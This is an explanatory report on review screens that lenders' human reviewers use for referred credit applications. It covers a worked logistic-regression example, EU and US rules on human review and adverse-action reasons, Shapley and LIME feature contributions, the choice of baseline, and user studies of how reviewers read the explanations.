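# Review screens for human credit decisions: feature contributions, population comparisons and similar past cases

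## How a credit application reaches a human reviewer

A review screen, or workbench, is software that shows a reviewer at a bank an application for credit alongside a statistical model's assessment of it, and records the reviewer's decision. The reviewer may be a loan officer, an underwriter or a risk analyst. Lenders generally let the model decide the clear applications alone and send the doubtful ones to a reviewer. In the European Union, an applicant refused by a computer can also insist that a person review the case.

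Besides the application itself, the screen may show how much each fact about the applicant changed the model's estimate, how the applicant compares with other applicants, and what happened to similar applicants in the past. How useful this evidence is to a reviewer depends on the kind of case and on what the reviewer can find out that the model cannot use.

### From the application form to a probability

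Applicants first tell the lender their income, employment and debts. A credit bureau, which gathers records of loans, cards and payments from many lenders, supplies the applicant's credit history and usually a score that summarizes it. Some lenders also read the applicant's bank transactions. Joseph Moss explains in International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) that a year of transactions may be reduced to a handful of variables: average income, how much it fluctuates, regular commitments, the frequency of overdrafts, and what normally remains after essential spending. The model then compares this combination of variables with the records of earlier borrowers who the lender knows repaid or defaulted.

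The model estimates the applicant's probability of default, the chance that they will fail to repay within a set period. Banks commonly use a period of one year and treat a borrower who is 90 days behind on payments as in default.

Take an invented applicant, Ms Brandt, who asks for €10,000 over four years. Her lender's model uses four facts.

| Fact | Ms Brandt | Where the lender gets it |
|---|---|---|
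| Debt as a share of income | 42% | Application form and bureau file |
| Card utilisation (card balance as a share of the credit limit) | 78% | Bureau file |
| Time in current job | 5 months | Application form |
| Missed payments | 0 | Bureau file |

The model is a logistic regression, a standard technique in credit scoring for decades. It works in two steps:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + b₄x₄

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

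Each x is one of the four facts, and each b is a weight that the lender estimated from past loans. The sum z is the log-odds of default, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of default to the chance of repayment. The second step converts z into the chance of default, a number between 0 and 1. For Ms Brandt, z is −1.50, which gives 1 / (1 + 4.48), or 18.2%. The weights are the same for every applicant, and no fact outside the four can change the result.

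Her lender approves applications automatically when the probability is below 8% and refuses them automatically when it is above 25%. Ms Brandt's probability of 18.2% falls in the referral band between those thresholds.

A lender would put the band there because a reviewer's findings are most likely to change the decision near the break-even point. Suppose the lender earns €1,500 if Ms Brandt repays and loses €7,500 if she defaults. It breaks even at a default probability of 1,500 / (1,500 + 7,500), which is 16.7%. At 18.2% it can expect to lose about €138 on the loan, so the estimate alone narrowly favours refusal. A reviewer who learned something that lowered the risk by two percentage points would have reason to lend. For an applicant at 5% the expected gain is €1,050, and for one at 40% the expected loss is €2,100. Few things a reviewer could discover in twenty minutes would reverse either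 decision, and the reviewer's time costs money.

### Front-desk staff and risk analysts

*The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, uses interviews with people who work in lending to describe how referred cases move through German banks. A bureau or another outside company typically first checks income, credit history, debts and repayment behaviour. The resulting score goes into the bank's own "traffic light" model, where green means approval and red means refusal. Yellow, the equivalent of Ms Brandt's referral band, means the recommendation is unclear and a person must decide.

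Two groups of staff handle the application. Front-desk employees take it in, advise the applicant and help to prevent mistakes on the form. They can see the score, but they cannot decide an application when the data are clear, and they decide other applications only in exceptional cases. Yellow cases go to risk analysts, who examine each one and make the final decision. HIIG's researchers conclude that the usual picture of the "human in the loop", a single person who monitors and controls an automated system, does not fit lending.

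This division of labour matters for the design of review screens because the employee who has talked to the applicant is usually not the one who decides. If Ms Brandt explains at the front desk why she changed jobs and nobody writes it down, the analyst will see only "5 months".

HIIG's researchers also found that the procedures in wide use are mostly rigid if-then rules, and that adaptive AI is still uncommon in assessing creditworthiness. A rule such as "refuse anyone with less than six months in the job" would exclude Ms Brandt however well she had paid her debts. Her lender instead uses a logistic regression, which adds the facts together before applying a cut-off, so her clean payment record can offset her short time in the job. The regression doesn't adapt from one case to the next either, because its weights stay fixed until the lender estimates them again.

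Some of the bank employees HIIG interviewed did not know whether their bank used rules or AI. The researchers warned that this could lead staff to accept the system's recommendations uncritically or question them too much.

### What a reviewer can add

Much of what a reviewer knows beyond the score is soft information, meaning facts that bear on repayment but do not fit a standard field. One business adviser told HIIG about parents whose income had dropped temporarily while they were on parental leave. He would never have thought they could get a mortgage, but a caseworker found their situation understandable and told him to "just process it manually." HIIG's other example is collateral, such as property, that the automated check overlooks. Both examples come from interviews with people who do the work, and interviews cannot establish whether the parents repaid or how many people granted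 similar exceptions failed to repay.

In Ms Brandt's case, the obvious question is about her job. Five months in it could mean that she moved directly from one permanent post to a better-paid one in the same trade, or that she had been out of work for a year and is still on probation, which in Germany can last six months. The model cannot distinguish the two cases because both produce the same input x.

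When the data is wrong, the reviewer does not need to weigh anything against the model. Suppose Ms Brandt owes €1,560 on a card whose limit the bureau records as €2,000, which gives the 78%. If her bank raised the limit to €5,000 last spring and the bureau has not updated its record, the true figure is 31%. The sensible course is to correct the entry and run the model again, because a reviewer who keeps the wrong figure and adjusts for it by judgement cannot know how large the adjustment should be.

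Lenders call a reviewer's decision an override when it departs from the model's recommendation. Since 18.2% is slightly above the break-even point, approving Ms Brandt would be an override, and so would refusing an applicant at 10%. An override makes sense when the reviewer has information that the model lacked, but much less sense when the reviewer is reacting to something the model has already counted. For example, a reviewer who marks Ms Brandt down because "5 months" looks worrying has counted her short time in the job twice.

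Soft information does not always lead to a sound decision either. HIIG's researchers list prejudice against particular life circumstances among the things that can distort an employee's assessment. A separate body of research examines whether reviewers notice and correct discrimination in a model.

### Loans that nobody made

A lender learns whether a loan is repaid only if it makes the loan. Researchers call the resulting gap in the data "selective labels". A label is the recorded outcome, repaid or defaulted, that a model learns from.

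Suppose 1,000 people apply, the lender approves 700, and 35 of those default. The default rate among borrowers is 5%, and the lender has no rate for the 300 people it refused. The rate among all applicants would have been 3.5% if all 300 had borrowed and repaid, and 33.5% if they had all borrowed and defaulted. Both extremes are implausible, but the lender can't rule them out from its own repayment records.

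Reviewers make this gap harder to repair, because they select applicants on grounds that the records may not contain. Of 100 referred applicants who, like Ms Brandt, have spent less than six months in their job, reviewers might approve 40, mostly people who could produce a permanent contract. If 4 of those 40 default and 15 of the other 60 would have defaulted, the true default rate for the whole group is 19%. But when the lender estimates its model again, it has outcomes only for the 40 and no field for the contract. The reviewers' good judgement therefore makes the new model worse, because the model will put the risk of people with a short time in the job at around 10%, about half the true rate.

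The same gap makes it harder to judge the reviewers. If the reviewer overrides the model and lends to Ms Brandt, the lender will know in a few years whether she repaid, but if the reviewer refuses her, the lender will never know whether she would have. A lender that only counts bad loans will therefore catch reviewers who are too generous and miss those who are too strict.

### European law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation is a refusal of credit. Exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. In both cases, the lender must still let the applicant obtain human intervention, express their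 point of view and contest the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, that a credit bureau makes an automated decision under this article when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly". This had been unclear for some years because the bureau only calculates the score, while the bank decides whether to lend. The case concerned a person who was refused a loan after the lender received a score from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau. The judges reasoned that otherwise the bureau would owe applicants nothing because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. The Court set no threshold for "strongly". A lender's reviewer who nearly always follows the score may therefore not count as human involvement.

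In *Better together*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) cite the ruling as one of two in which the Court linked meaningful human intervention to the fairness of a decision. Article 22 may change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed new wording that would make it easier for companies to rely on the contract exception.

Of all the European provisions, Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, comes closest to regulating the review screen itself. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which under Annex III include those used to assess people's creditworthiness, with an exception for fraud detection. Makers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools" (quoted in IBM's *What is human-in-the-loop?*). The overseers must understand the system's limits and be able to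 override it. Article 14 also mentions the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not apply yet. Lenders were to comply from 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force. According to the National Law Review, it moves the date for the uses in Annex III, including credit assessment, to 2 December 2027. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* specifies that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Article 14. The legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up the necessary authorities. Even after December 2027, providers of credit models will assess their own conformity and will not need an outside body to certify a model beforehand, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act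 Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The Act also may not cover a model like the one that scored Ms Brandt. Its definition of an AI system leaves out software that only executes rules written by people, which would exclude many of the if-then systems that HIIG found in German banks. The Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 also exclude some uses of linear and logistic regression. It is disputable whether a conventional credit scorecard is one of those uses.

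The revised Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, avoids this doubt because it refers to automated processing of personal data, whether or not the processing uses AI. Member states have had to apply it since 20 November 2026. When a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing, the consumer can ask for human intervention. This includes a clear explanation of the assessment and the logic of the processing, a chance for the consumer to express a view, and a review of both the assessment and the decision. The condition is much easier to meet than that of Article 22, which requires a decision based solely on automated processing. The directive excludes mortgages and most other consumer loans above €100,000.

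This last text probably has the most immediate effect on Ms Brandt's lender. An applicant at 30%, whom the model refuses automatically, can now ask for a review too. Reviewers will therefore see cases from outside the referral band, each with a firm recommendation from the model to refuse.

### American law and the bank supervisors

Loan applicants in the United States have no general right to a human decision, but they have a right to reasons if a lender refuses them credit or charges them more for it. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, both in force since the 1970s, the lender must send an adverse-action notice. The notice must explain the principal reasons specifically and accurately, according to FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models* (2026). A lender "can't just say 'The AI said so,'" according to Peter Idziak, a lawyer who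 advises mortgage companies, quoted in *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026).

The notice must give the reasons the lender actually used. If a reviewer refuses Ms Brandt because of something she said about her job, a notice that cites her card utilisation would be inaccurate, even though it raised her score. An American review screen therefore needs a place for reviewers to record their own reasons, separately from the model's.

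By June 2026, Sexton reports, federal examiners were asking banks in routine examinations what human oversight they had over automated systems in higher-risk areas such as lending. On 4 November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises the large national banks, issued a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), that covers credit decisions among other uses. "Super intelligence" is the current US administration's term for what earlier texts called artificial intelligence.

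The OCC's framework (2026) ties the strength of a bank's controls to the consequences of failure. A simple automated agent with authority to make payments may need more control than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the framework's two forms of oversight. With a human in the loop, a person reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it. With a human on the loop, a person monitors the system and has the authority and the practical ability to step in. Referring an application to a reviewer puts a human in the loop, while automatic approvals and refusals can have at most a human on the loop.

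The framework is not binding, and the law firm's lawyers read it as creating no new expectations for banks, but Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, notes that banks tend to follow such guidance closely. It is largely irrelevant to Ms Brandt's model, though. The OCC explains in a footnote that the framework is better suited to generative and agentic systems, meaning those that produce text or act on their own. Other models, including ordinary scorecards, remain under the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), guidance that three federal agencies revised in April.

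### Officials who doubt the safeguard

In May 2026, officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, the international body that monitors the financial system, warned that having a person oversee individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). They wanted firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as firms would have done before the technology arrived.

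Sarah Breeden, deputy governor of the Bank of England, has also said that having a human in the loop for every action of an AI agent is "unlikely to be realistic", as quoted in Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. In February, members of a consortium that the Bank convenes thought that keeping a human in the loop would come under increasing strain as firms adopt agents, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026).

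None of these officials was talking about loan referrals, and part of their argument does not apply to lenders. An agent may take thousands of small actions an hour, but a lender controls how many cases its reviewers get by setting the width of its referral band. If 1,000 people apply each day and 15% fall in the band, reviewing each case for twenty minutes takes 50 hours, or about seven reviewers, which is feasible. A lender with only four reviewers has cut each review to about eleven minutes, though its organisation chart will not show this.

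Corrêa and colleagues collect three objections to human oversight: that overseers lack time, that they rely too much on the system, and that they know too little to challenge it. The last two apply to credit at least as well as to generative AI. The third fits what HIIG heard from bank employees who could not tell what kind of system they were working with.

To Corrêa and colleagues, the extra safeguard still seems preferable, at least from a regulator's point of view. A person may catch errors and bias, can bear responsibility, which software cannot, and can respond to circumstances, as the caseworker did with the parents on leave. There is also some support for keeping reviewers from the Bank of England's consortium. According to the bank's June minutes, a working group that month counted the human in the loop among the features that help make generative AI explainable and transparent.

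The argument from error is the weakest of these until someone shows that reviewers catch more errors than they introduce. The arguments from responsibility and circumstance depend less on accuracy, but they also assume a reviewer with the time and authority to disagree. A European lender can make an executive answerable for its entire lending process, but it must still provide a person to review Ms Brandt's assessment if she asks for one.

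## Feature contributions: what moved this applicant's score

The reviewer who opens Ms Brandt's file sees a probability of default of 18.2%, slightly above the lender's break-even point. One panel of the review screen can break that figure down into feature contributions. A feature is a fact that goes into the model, and its contribution is the amount by which it moved the model's output away from a stated baseline. The baseline is the applicant or group of applicants with whom the lender compares Ms Brandt.

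### From the average applicant to Ms Brandt

Ms Brandt's lender uses a model that adds up weighted facts about an applicant to produce the log-odds of default, so each fact's contribution takes only a short calculation. It is the model's weight for that fact multiplied by the difference between Ms Brandt's value and the average applicant's.

| Fact | Ms Brandt | Average applicant | Weight | Contribution |
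|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt as a share of income (%) | 42 | 30 | 0.04 | +0.48 |
| Card utilisation (%) | 78 | 38 | 0.015 | +0.60 |
| Months in current job | 5 | 50 | −0.01 | +0.45 |
| Missed payments | 0 | 0.4 | 0.70 | −0.28 |

An applicant with exactly average values has log-odds of −2.75, or a 6.0% chance of default. Ms Brandt's four contributions add up to +1.25, which raises her log-odds to −1.50 and her chance of default to 18.2%. Three of them increase her estimated risk, while her clean payment record reduces it.

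Contributions in log-odds add up, but few people think in log-odds. A contribution of +0.60 multiplies the odds of default by 1.82 whatever the applicant's other facts, but its effect in percentage points depends on the starting probability. If the average applicant's utilisation rose to 78% and nothing else changed, the probability would rise from 6.0% to 10.4%, or 4.4 points. If utilisation were the last of Ms Brandt's four facts to change, the same +0.60 would raise her probability from 10.9% to 18.2%, or 7.3 points. A sensible design might be to draw the bars in log-odds and label only the start and the end as percentages.

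The panel is most useful for deciding what to check. The break-even probability of 16.7% corresponds to log-odds of −1.61, only 0.11 away from Ms Brandt's score. A utilisation figure eight points too high would account for the whole difference. If the bureau has missed the increase in her card limit and the true figure is 31%, utilisation's contribution falls from +0.60 to about −0.1, and her probability of default falls to 9.9%.

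### Shapley values

In many newer credit models, the contribution of one fact depends on the values of the others. Gradient-boosted trees, for example, combine the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, and can count a nearly full credit card more heavily against an applicant who has also missed payments. A fact's contribution therefore can't be calculated by multiplying its value by a single weight, as it can in a simple weighted sum.

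Lloyd Shapley solved a similar problem in 1953, when he worked out how to divide the winnings of a team among players who had contributed jointly. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied his solution to models under the name SHAP. The Shapley value of fact i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of facts in the model, and S is a set of facts that does not include i. The sum runs over every such set, including the empty one. v(S) is the model's average output when the facts in S have the applicant's values and the rest come from the baseline. The second bracket is the change in output when fact i switches from its baseline value to the applicant's, with the facts in S already switched.

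The first bracket is a weight. If we switch the facts one at a time, in every possible order, the weight is the share of orders in which exactly the facts in S come before i. Ms Brandt's four facts have 24 possible orders. For any one fact, the weight is 1/4 for the empty set, 1/12 for each of the three sets with one other fact and the three sets with two, and 1/4 for the set of all three. These weights add up to 1, so a Shapley value is a weighted average of the changes that a fact makes.

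In a linear model, the change is the same in every order. Switching Ms Brandt's utilisation from 38% to 78% adds 0.015 × 40 whether or not her debts have already switched. The average of identical numbers is that number, so the formula reduces to

φᵢ = bᵢ (xᵢ − mean of xᵢ)

This is the calculation in the table. It assumes the facts are independent of one another, or at least that the lender fills in the missing ones as if they were. Lundberg and Lee give the model's intercept b as the starting point for the linear case, but the contributions add up to the score only if they start from the average applicant's output. For Ms Brandt's lender, the intercept is −4.30 and the average applicant's output is −2.75.

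A small change to the model shows why the Shapley value takes an average. Suppose the lender adds the term 0.01 × utilisation × missed payments. Ms Brandt's log-odds stay at −1.50, because she has missed no payments and the term is zero for her. The average applicant's log-odds rise by 0.15, to −2.60. The difference between the two therefore shrinks by 0.15, and the lender has to divide that change between utilisation and missed payments. If utilisation switches from the average to Ms Brandt's value while missed payments are still at the average of 0.4, the term rises by 0.16. If missed payments have already switched to her value of zero, the term does not change. The Shapley value averages these two results, so utilisation gains 0.08 and its total contribution becomes +0.68. The contribution of missed payments goes from −0.28 to −0.51. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using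 Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the American bank Wells Fargo, derives this two-fact case from first principles and shows that extending it to more facts leads to Shapley's formula.

Lundberg and Lee argue for the formula from three properties. The contributions must add up to the model's output, an absent fact must get zero, and if the model changes so that a fact counts for more, that fact's contribution must not fall. Among methods that explain a prediction as a sum, only Shapley values satisfy all three. The proof does not specify how to fill in the missing facts, however, and most of the practical disputes are about that.

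Exact calculation also takes much more computation as the number of facts grows. Four facts have 16 combinations of switched and unswitched values, but twenty have more than a million. Software for large models therefore estimates the values from a sample of combinations or uses shortcuts for particular types of model.

### LIME

The main alternative is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), introduced in 2016. It creates many variations of the applicant's file and runs each through the credit model. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the variations closest to the real file. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation.

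LIME estimates how the output changes when the features vary slightly from the applicant's values, while Shapley values divide the whole difference between the applicant's output and a baseline among the features. LIME run on the raw facts behind Ms Brandt's log-odds would recover the lender's own weights. Missed payments would have the largest weight, 0.70, even though she has missed none, because the weight measures the effect of one additional missed payment.

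LIME's developers chose its definition of closeness by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee showed that the contributions may then not add up to the score, and they derived different weights that make the same kind of regression return Shapley values. For refusals, Nair and colleagues point out that a straight line fitted around the refused applicant may also describe the model poorly near an approved applicant with a very different file.

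### The choice of baseline

A lender might reasonably want to compare Ms Brandt with the people it approves instead of everyone who applies. Suppose approved borrowers on average have debts of 26% of income, utilisation of 30%, 60 months in their job and 0.2 missed payments. Some analysts don't subtract an average. For example, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, calculate contributions to a logistic regression as weight times value, which is the same as using a baseline of zero for every fact. Here are Ms Brandt's contributions under all three conventions.

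| | Average applicant | Average approved borrower | Zero on every fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting log-odds | −2.75 (6.0%) | −3.27 (3.7%) | −4.30 (1.3%) |
| Debt as a share of income | +0.48 | +0.64 | +1.68 |
| Card utilisation | +0.60 | +0.72 | +1.17 |
| Time in current job | +0.45 | +0.55 | −0.05 |
| Missed payments | −0.28 | −0.14 | 0 |
| Ms Brandt's log-odds | −1.50 (18.2%) | −1.50 (18.2%) | −1.50 (18.2%) |

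The arithmetic is correct in every column, and only the baseline differs between them. Against approved borrowers, all three adverse facts count more heavily against Ms Brandt, and her clean record counts for less because most approved borrowers have one too. Against the zero baseline, debt becomes a larger factor than utilisation, and her five months in the job count slightly in her favour because the imaginary comparison applicant started today.

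Nair and colleagues list several other reference points. Lenders often use the best or nearly best value of each fact, which makes almost everything about an applicant look like a shortcoming. Nair and colleagues think a percentile such as the median is more reasonable. Another option is the nearest point at which the lender would have approved the application. This shows the applicant the smallest change that would have been enough, but it gives each applicant a different baseline. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) reports that the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, accepts comparisons with applicants at or slightly above the passing score and comparisons with all applicants.

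Sudjianto and Burakov measured how much the choice of baseline, the group an applicant is compared with, can matter. They simulated credit records, trained a boosted-tree model on them, and explained 400 refusals in each of five runs. They compared each refused applicant first with 50 random applicants who had only just passed, and then with the 50 just-passing applicants most similar to them according to the model's trees. Switching groups changed the leading reason for 32% of the refused applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula, while keeping the same comparison group, changed it in 7% of cases, so the choice of baseline mattered more than the model's errors.

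One of Sudjianto and Burakov's simulated applicants was more than 90 days late on an account and was using 53% of a $30,809 credit limit. The random comparison group also used 53% of its credit on average, but only about half of its members had ever been late. Compared with this group, the applicant's late payment contributed +1.87 and card borrowing −0.07. Everyone in the similar group had been late at some point, but they used only 27% of their credit on average. Compared with them, late payment contributed only +0.61 and card borrowing +1.14. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this applicant because it was the most extreme case of its kind, but the mechanism is the same in Ms Brandt's table. If her lender compared her only with people who had been in their jobs for six months on average, her short time in the job would contribute +0.01.

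A review screen should therefore name the baseline in words next to the chart, for example "compared with the average approved borrower", and show its probability. Every reviewer should see the same baseline, or two colleagues could disagree about Ms Brandt's main weakness because their screens use different settings. An American lender should also choose the baseline early, because if the screen and the refusal notice use different ones, the reviewer may see one leading reason while the applicant receives another.

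### Importance, causes, advice and legal reasons

Four other ideas are easy to confuse with feature contributions. One is global importance, which is how much a fact matters across all applicants, usually measured as the average size of its contributions. A single missed payment adds 0.70 to the log-odds, more than any bar on Ms Brandt's chart, so missed payments may well be among the most important facts in the model overall, even though they have the smallest contribution for her.

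A feature's contribution shows how the model reached its output, not what causes default. Ms Brandt's +0.45 for time in the job doesn't show whether her new job makes her less likely to repay. The weight on that feature reflects a pattern in past loans, which may exist because people in insecure work change jobs more often.

Contributions are also a poor guide to what an applicant should change. In Ms Brandt's model, paying her card down to 38% of its limit would remove the +0.60 and bring her to 10.9%. But if she borrowed the money elsewhere, her total debt would stay the same, and her finances might not justify the improvement. Her time in the job contributes +0.45, but waiting a year would take off only 0.12. In a model with interactions, even the direction of a change's effect is uncertain, because the contribution compares only her present value with the baseline, not the values in between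 or beyond.

Legal reason codes are the last of the four. When an American lender refuses an application because of a score, it commonly picks its reasons from a standard list of numbered statements, such as the one FICO (2013) publishes for its widely used credit scores. The CFPB, the US regulator for consumer finance, sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. For credit bureau scores, Federal Reserve Board (2011) rules call for up to four key factors, or five if one is the number of recent credit enquiries.

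A reason code carries much less information than a contribution. According to the CFPB, a lender may list "length of residence" on a notice without explaining that the period was too short. Ms Brandt's codes would probably list her utilisation, her debts and her time in the job, with no amounts, and would leave out the payment record that helped her. Her reviewer also needs the facts in her favour, so a panel that reuses the refusal codes would give a one-sided picture.

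### Facts that overlap

A large card balance raises both Ms Brandt's utilisation and her total debt. Her two largest contributions therefore partly reflect the same borrowing, and a reviewer who counts them as separate warnings will overestimate the case against her. The lender estimated the model's weights together, so they already allow for some of this overlap, but the chart does not show it.

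Sudjianto and Burakov propose a separate measure of how much a fact adds once the rest of the file is known. Suppose applicants who match Ms Brandt in everything except card borrowing default 10% of the time, and adding her card borrowing raises the estimate to 20%. The odds rise by a factor of 2.25, so the additional evidence from card borrowing is ln(2.25), or 0.81. Among their simulated refusals, card borrowing contributed an average of 0.42 to the score gap, but its additional evidence averaged only 0.19 because late payments and credit enquiries already reflected much of the same financial stress.

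Overlap also causes trouble in the Shapley formula, which has to fill in missing facts. If the software draws the missing values from the whole population without regard to the facts it already has, it can produce impossible files, such as one with a €1,560 balance, a €500 limit and 10% utilisation. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this particular problem by switching balance, limit and utilisation as one block.

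Alternatively, the software can draw the missing values only from people who resemble the applicant on the known facts. This makes the files realistic, but it can assign a contribution to a fact that the model never uses. Suppose Ms Brandt's bureau file also lists recent credit enquiries, which her lender's model ignores. If people with as many enquiries as she has use 20 percentage points more of their card limits than average, this method moves 0.15 of the +0.60 from utilisation to enquiries. The result may be informative about Ms Brandt, but it misrepresents how the model scored her. An American lender that copied "enquiries" into a refusal notice would be naming a factor that its model had not scored.

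*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84% of the practitioners interviewed had encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. In an online study of how data scientists resolve these conflicts, 86% of responses came from people who either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. A reviewer with twenty minutes for a case is no better placed to choose between methods. The lender's modelling team should pick one beforehand and record why, because a screen that offers several would encourage reviewers to use the one that supports the decision they already prefer.

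### What a simpler model avoids

An additive model calculates a separate amount for each fact about the applicant and adds the amounts together. Each amount may follow a curve rather than a straight line as the fact's value changes. Nair and colleagues show that, once the lender has chosen a reference applicant, a fact's contribution is the applicant's amount for that fact minus the reference applicant's. The software can calculate this difference exactly, so no approximation method is needed, and the result does not depend on the order in which facts are switched from the reference applicant's values to the applicant's.

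The traditional points scorecard belongs to this family. The lender divides each fact into bands and gives every band a "weight of evidence", the logarithm of the share of defaulters in the band divided by the share of other borrowers in it. If 30% of defaulters but only 10% of other borrowers have utilisation above 75%, the weight of evidence for that band is ln(3), or 1.10. A logistic regression then multiplies these values by coefficients, and the lender converts the products into points, which Ms Brandt's reviewer could read off a printed sheet.

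The drawback of a scorecard is that it treats a band the same way in every file. As Sudjianto and Burakov observe, utilisation of 85% has the same weight of evidence for someone with fifteen years of clean credit history as for someone with two years and recent arrears. Boosted trees can distinguish these cases. Additive models also do not solve two of the earlier problems. Someone must still choose a baseline, and the points do not show how overlapping facts share their effect. But for a lender whose reviewers must explain and challenge individual scores, a panel that exactly reproduces the model's arithmetic is a considerable advantage.

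### An audit with fraud analysts

All these technical choices would matter less if reviewers made the same decisions whichever version they saw. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, April 2026) reports a test of this. The researchers, most of whom work at the fraud-detection software company Feedzai, compared eight versions of the Shapley value, which differ only in how they fill in missing facts, with a control condition that had no explanation.

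Thirty-seven participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from five datasets: two on credit, one on income, one on health risks in pregnancy, and one of real card payments from Feedzai's systems. Each participant saw different versions in random order without knowing which was which. The researchers trained neural networks to produce every version in the same way, so that differences in software would not affect the comparison.

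The screen resembled the one in front of Ms Brandt's reviewer. It showed the model's score and its percentile, a bar chart of the four largest contributions, and short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". Fixed rules produced these sentences. Geng and colleagues found that language models given the same job keep a ranking they are given but often get it wrong when they must work it out themselves. Participants could also look through the facts of the case. They then decided "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and marked the explanation as clear or confusing.

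The table gives the results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. For accuracy and confidence, the comparison is with no explanation; for clarity, it is with the average explanation.

| Version | Source of the missing facts | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Zero for every fact | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Mean baseline | The average of each fact | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
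| Uniform | Any value in the range, all equally likely | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Marginal | Values taken together from other records | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Joint-marginal | Each value taken separately from other records | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Conditional | Records that resemble the case on the known facts | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Counterfactual | Altered cases with a different outcome | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
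| Filtered conditional | Records whose scores fall in a chosen range | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

No version of the explanation reliably improved accuracy. The standard errors are about 0.2, so a modest gain or loss from any one of them is still possible. If participants were right 75% of the time without an explanation, accuracy would be 78% under the best estimate in the table and 70% under the worst, and neither difference is statistically distinguishable from zero. Explanations did not reliably speed up the slowest reviews either. The professionals were about 12% quicker than the other participants on a typical case, but no more accurate.

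The odds of a higher confidence rating did rise, by about half or more, with the mean-baseline, conditional and counterfactual versions. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see this as a serious risk of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. The concern is reasonable, but greater confidence is not the same as over-reliance, which means following the model when it is wrong. Larger errors in the model's score went with far lower odds of a correct decision (odds ratio 0.19), which is a more direct sign of over-reliance. People were mostly unable to correct the model's errors, with or without a chart.

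Participants found the joint-marginal version clearest. For an additive model like the one that scored Ms Brandt, it gives the same contributions in log-odds as the mean baseline and the marginal version: weight times distance from the mean. The choice among these three would therefore make little difference to her lender. The filtered conditional version comes closest to comparing her with approved borrowers, but participants tended to find it confusing. The lender might still prefer that baseline for legal reasons, but it should not assume that reviewers will find it easy to understand.

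Common technical measures of explanation quality did not predict which versions participants would find clear, so these software tests could not replace asking people. Explanations that concentrated on a few facts, as designers often recommend, were associated with lower confidence.

The operational part of the study concerned fraud, which limits what a lender can learn from it. A fraud analyst judges whether a payment is genuine and may learn the answer within weeks, whereas a loan reviewer estimates what someone will do over several years and can ask for a payslip. The two credit datasets bring the study closer to lending, but most participants said they had no particular knowledge of the subject. They also had only the file and could not verify its entries. If the main value of contributions is to show Ms Brandt's reviewer which entry to verify, the experiment could not measure that value.

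### Reading too much into the chart

People can draw unsupported conclusions even from a correct chart with a sensible baseline. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, September 2026) studied how this happens with an invented lender that used a neural network to decide on credit card limit increases.

The initial interviews were with nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. All nine could tell from the chart which facts contributed most and whether each had helped or hurt. But four thought the sign and size of a contribution showed what would happen if the fact changed. One reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, "so their values were low and we need to increase them". The chart doesn't support this, because a value can also hurt a score by being too high.

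Adding more charts did not solve the problem. Xuan and colleagues showed participants a dashboard that also contained the smallest changes that would have led to approval, and curves showing how the score would change with each fact. Together, the three displays contained the answers to every question, but participants tended to pick a favourite and use the others to confirm what they already believed. A chatbot that only supplied the right chart for each question often did not correct the original misunderstanding.

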